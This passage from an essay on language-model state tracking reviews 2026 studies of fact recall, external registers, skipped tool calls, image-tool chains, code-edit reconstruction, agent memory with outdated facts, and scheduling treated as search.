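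A second experiment isolates the reason for the gap. Lencevicius created short episodes in which a model sees a fact early on and must pick it from ten options much later. The model can look the fact up again in only one of the two versions. With the full history, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna chose correctly in all 200 episodes of each version. When the harness dropped old turns, including the one with the fact, Luna still got all 200 right if it could look the fact up, but only 15 if it couldn't, about what guessing would give. Under the same conditions, Claude Haiku 5.5 got all 200 right with lookup and none without it, because it declined to choose an option when it couldn't recover the fact.

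Inviting Luna to take notes raised its score on the harder version only to 28.5%. Its notes contained the fact in 21.5% of episodes, and it used the fact in all of them, so most of the other 7 percentage points came from lucky guesses. Luna's main problem was failing to write the fact down before it was needed.

The tasks are simple and artificial and the two models are small, but the contrast is very large and fits the first row of the opening table. Forgetting a fact does little harm when a tool can supply it again. A search produces many facts that no tool stores, such as which colours the model has already tried at each point, and any of them may matter later.

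### Reading events and keeping the state separately

If storing the state outside the model makes tracking easier, a weak tracker should improve a lot when it only has to read the events. Lee tested this in November 2026 in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*. A frozen model, whose weights stay fixed, reads each event, and a small program called a register keeps the state. Five objects have 120 possible orders, so the register looks up each new order in a 120-by-120 table.

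Without the register or any visible reasoning, the models almost always failed after two shuffles. Qwen3.5-0.8B gave the right order in 296 of 299 cases after one shuffle, but in only 2 of 299 after two. The much larger Qwen3.8-27B got 3 of 100 right after two shuffles. It typically copied the second shuffle as its answer. When it could write out intermediate steps, it got 96 of 100 right. The theory about circuits can't explain this failure, just as it can't explain failures on other short lists.

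Lee then trained a small add-on to read events from the 0.8B model's internal activity. The combined system read every event correctly in all 299 test documents, each with 43,687 events. On another machine, it misread one event in one of 299 new documents, the 278th. A register never makes a tracking error of its own, but it can't correct a reading error, so its state was wrong from that event to the end.

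Commercial models need no add-on because they can list the events themselves. Lee wrote five documents in which five people swap rooms 1,000 times, and seven models attempted the task under two conditions. In one, each model had to work out the final rooms by reasoning. In the other, it listed the swaps 50 lines at a time, and the register worked out the final rooms from the list.

| Model | Documents solved by reasoning | Documents solved with the register |
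|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The strongest models could track 1,000 swaps on their own, but the register made this faster and cheaper. Sonnet's median time fell from 136 to 10 seconds, partly because it could read several parts of a document at once, and its average cost fell from 33 to 15 cents. Nemotron scored zero partly because of its output limit, which it reached on every document without giving an answer.

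The same pattern appears on StateBench's swap lists of about 32,000 tokens. GPT-6 Sol solved none of the 30 on its own, and one at high effort with four times the output limit. It solved 27 when it could run code and all 30 with the register.

The room documents, though, didn't require a language model. Every line had the same format, so a regular expression (a pattern for matching text) could pick out the names. With a program that applied the swaps, it solved all 15 documents, which had 100, 300 or 1,000 events each, and took less than a millisecond on the longest.

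A model becomes useful when events are described in ordinary prose, but reading them correctly is then the hard part. Lee took 500 comments from software projects, such as "moving this to the next release", and asked which value had changed. A 4-billion-parameter model trained for the task got 68.8% right, compared with 61.0% for predicting from how often each value occurred and 4.6% for a hand-written parser. An exact register is of limited use when the model misreads nearly a third of the events. On questions about long conversations, Lee found that adding the register lowered GPT-6.1 Terra's score from 94.7% to 86.0%.

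### Skipped calls

A tool that holds the correct state doesn't help a model that never reads it. In *MANTRA*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) tested six models, most of them small, on 285 tasks governed by written manuals, such as changing a shop order or buying office equipment. A program checked which calls each model made, their details and their order. Each model attempted every task five times.

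The tasks usually need only a few steps, but the models often failed. On the telecom tasks, GPT-5.4-mini followed the manual in 56.8% of attempts, and in all five attempts on 45.2% of tasks. Of the 10,895 failed checks across all models, 76% failed because the model never made a necessary call, 20% because it made a forbidden one, and only 2% because it made the right calls in the wrong order.

The models therefore rarely had trouble with the sequence of calls itself, which fits the idea that ordinary chains have few possible sequences. But the 2% is an underestimate, because when a model acted too early, the program usually recorded a missing lookup or a forbidden call. In one task, a customer wanted to exchange an item. Qwen3.6 36B made six lookups, found that the order could no longer be changed, and correctly left it alone. Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 8B looked at the order once and immediately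 tried to change it. Both failed all five attempts.

A model has to make the lookups that could change its decision, and the first one it thinks of may not be enough. Anand and colleagues argue that a habit of reading before acting separates the strongest models from the weakest, but their own figures for shop orders complicate this. On those tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4 8B always made at least one lookup before changing anything, yet they passed only about 29% of attempts.

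The failures are better evidence of how weak models follow manuals than of the limits of tool use, since none of the six models was a leading one in 2026. The failures also involve no search, because the models skip checks that the manual specifies.

### Tools that return a bad result without an error

A failed booking usually produces an error message, but a badly chosen image filter just returns a worse image. *VTC-Bench* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests chains of image-processing tools, using 680 questions about pictures and 32 tools for operations such as rotating, sharpening and finding edges. The reference solutions use five tools on average, and many tools need the output of an earlier one.

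Gemini 3 Pro scored 51.2% with tools, the highest of the 19 models, but it scored 44.4% without them. GPT-5.2 rose from 36.0% to 44.6% when it could write image-processing code. Several open models did slightly worse with tools than without.

Models also used the tools inefficiently. With the ready-made tools, GPT-5.2 made about 13 calls per question, but only about two contributed to the final answer. Gemini 3 Flash made fewer than two calls per question and got 50.7% right. So a chain of tool calls shorter than the reference isn't necessarily a failure, especially if the model can get most of the information it needs without them.

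For three of the models, the researchers also put the reference chain of tools in the prompt. This helped Gemini 3 Flash and an open Qwen model somewhat, but hardly helped DeepEyes. Zhu and colleagues conclude that models have trouble working out the logic of a multi-step solution even when they know the right tools. But the prompt already included the sequence, so the remaining errors may come more from carrying it out. A model still has to choose coordinates, angles and colour ranges, and then judge whether the result looks right. In one of the paper's examples, a model drew lines and circles at guessed positions without first measuring them with a tool. In another, a model accepted a tool's result without comparing it with the original picture.

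The chain in VTC-Bench is short and the tools store every intermediate image, so a model rarely has much state to track. The difficulty, listed in the second row of the opening table, is that a mistake in the first step can go unnoticed until the answer is wrong, and by then the model can't easily tell which step caused the error.

### Code edits without access to the files

Programming agents can open a file to see what it contains now, so they don't have to track every change to a project, which may number in the thousands. Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) removed that option in *LEAPS*. They gave models the original files and a long series of real edits, then asked for three to five lines of the final code. The questions cover only lines that had changed, so copying the original lines always scores zero. In a related task, models had to find two edits that were in the wrong order.

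Four artificial tasks measure tracking more directly. In one, there are 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, and the model must answer a question about the balls on one table after a long series of swaps. The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and Gemini 3.5 Flash on inputs of 512,000 tokens at medium effort. These models were nearly perfect at looking up facts in texts of that length, but they often did no better than simple guesses at tracking the cups, piles of coins and a simulated market. Across the wider set of models, tracking scores fell steadily as inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

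Part of this comes from the setting, since the prompt told models not to rely on code and gave reasoning models only about 16,000 extra tokens. One Qwen model used its whole allowance listing swaps and stopped at the 817th. Only about one swap in a hundred involved the table in the question, so skipping the others would have saved most of those tokens. Yen and colleagues found that scores levelled off above 16,000 tokens for the open models whose allowance they varied, but they tested nothing above 32,000.

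*LEAPS* is therefore good evidence that models in 2026 couldn't reliably reconstruct a long history of changes from text within a modest allowance. It doesn't show that coding agents lose track of their files, because an agent that is unsure about a line can reopen the file. The results matter more for agents that rely on a record of past events and can't look up the current state.

### Outdated facts in an agent's memory

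A conversation is a record of that kind. If a user plans for 1,600 annotations and later reduces the number to 1,200, both figures remain in the transcript, much as "D is red" and "D is blue" both remain in a written search. Anything calculated from the first figure may also be out of date.

For *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), Fan, Liu and colleagues built 234 conversations with such changes, each spread over many sessions. They designed the conversations so that shortcuts such as trusting the most frequent figure would often give the wrong answer. All models ran with reasoning off. With the whole conversation in its context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 14.9% of the questions correctly and gave the outdated answer to 64.0%. The best model tested this way, GPT-5.4-Nano, got 27.7% right. Most of the conversations are only about 3,000 tokens long, so length can't be the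 main problem.

Finding the right passages helped only a little. The best retrieval method raised DeepSeek's score to 20.5%. StateMem, the paper's own system, raised it to 36.3% by keeping a list of current facts, marking facts that later ones had replaced, and recording which facts depended on others. Marking replaced facts produced the largest part of the gain, raising accuracy from 17.4% to 29.8%. DeepSeek's overall score was slightly higher without the dependency tracking.

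The advantage may be smaller elsewhere, because Fan and colleagues designed both the system and the traps, and they describe their margins as an upper bound. Stronger models with reasoning would probably also do better. But even StateMem's accuracy was well below half. A system that stores conversations has to determine which entry is current, while a calendar avoids this problem by replacing the old entry.

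### When a chain of calls becomes a search

Some tool chains are really search problems. Suppose a model has to schedule four meetings, A, B, C and D, at nine or ten o'clock. A and B share a participant, as do B and C, and C and D. Meetings that share a participant need different times, so this is the same puzzle as colouring four points in a row with two colours so that neighbours differ.

If the model books A and D at nine and B at ten, it reaches the dead end from the colouring example. The calendar shows that C clashes at either time, but not that the model should move D. The model can try a few changes when there are only four meetings, but with forty meetings and a dozen possible times it has to search, and it must do so itself because the calendar tool only reports clashes. The interactive pencil puzzles had the same structure, with a stored board and a rule checker, and remained difficult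 for many models.

Real tools can also make backtracking harder than it is in text. Some ARC-AGI-3 games have an undo action, but a model can't unsend a message, and cancelling a flight may cost money. If an earlier tool showed a code only once and the harness has since removed it from the context, the model may be unable to go back.

Success on ordinary tool chains is therefore weak evidence that a model can search unaided. A model that books a flight correctly has shown it can choose a suitable call, read the result and continue, often without undoing anything. Failure at search is just as weak as evidence that a model will fail at chains, because a model that can't colour a network in text may still handle long chains well if its tools hold the state and its mistakes show early. To predict how a model will do on a new tool task, it helps to estimate how often it will have to change a choice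 that looked fine when it was made.

For the forty meetings, the model could read all the calendars first, write a short program that gives the clashes to a solver, and book nothing until it has a complete timetable. It could then make the bookings in any order, with nothing to undo unless someone's calendar changed in the meantime.
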